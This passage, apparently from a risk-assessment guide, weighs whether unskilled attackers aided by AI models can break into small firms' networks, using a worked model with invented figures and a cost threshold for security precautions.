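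**Trend.** The need for computer skill is one of the barriers that fall fastest. Criminals could rent ready-made attacks by 2012, and open-weight models now trail the best closed models in hacking ability by about four to seven months. The same models help the firm only if someone there uses them to find and fix its security weaknesses.

Blackhole's customers did not have to understand the flaws they exploited, and they almost certainly infected at least one small firm's computer. This refutes the general claim that unskilled people can't do it. The evidence on the one-in-a-hundred claim is much weaker. Security researchers, not beginners, ran the Firefox tests. The British institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, although that may make them a better model of a small firm than of a bank. Police and insurers hear about successful break-ins far more often than failed attempts,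 so we can't calculate a success rate from their records.

Researchers could test the claim directly by attacking copies of firms' networks, with the firms' consent. If 300 independent attempts by beginners all failed, the claim would have good support for firms like those in the test.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes models that divide the effect of AI on cyberattacks into four parts: how many people attack, how often each one attacks, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much harm they cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating the risk without AI first, from historical rates where they exist. The table follows that order for an imaginary country, using invented inputs and a single success rate for all the steps of an attack.

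| Illustrative figures for one year | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled people who seriously try | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Firms that each of them tries | 20 | 40 |
| Success rate per firm | 0.5% | 2% |
| Break-ins | 100 | 1,200 |
| Total loss at $50,000 each | $5 million | $60 million |

Break-ins rise twelvefold, although the success rate rises only fourfold, because more people try and each tries more firms. With these inputs, the claim would be true without AI but false with it. The inputs show how easily the answer could change, but they are not evidence that it has changed.

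If the country has 200,000 small firms, each faces a 0.6% chance of such a break-in during the year with AI. If installing updates promptly and adding a second check at login would cost a firm $200 a year and halve its expected loss, the decision rule gives a threshold of $200 / (0.5 × $50,000) = 0.8%, so unskilled attackers alone would not justify the expense. But if skilled attackers add another 1%, and the precaution works equally well against them, the total of 1.6% is twice the threshold. The precaution is then worth paying for whether or not the claim about beginners is true.

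**Verdict and review date.** The owner could record the result like this:

> December 2026. The claim that only skilled people can break into a small firm's network is false. Nobody has tested the claim that a beginner would succeed against a particular firm in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, and we should not rely on it. We should install updates promptly and add the second login check. We should review this assessment in April 2027, or sooner if a developer releases a stronger open-weight model or researchers publish a trial with beginners.
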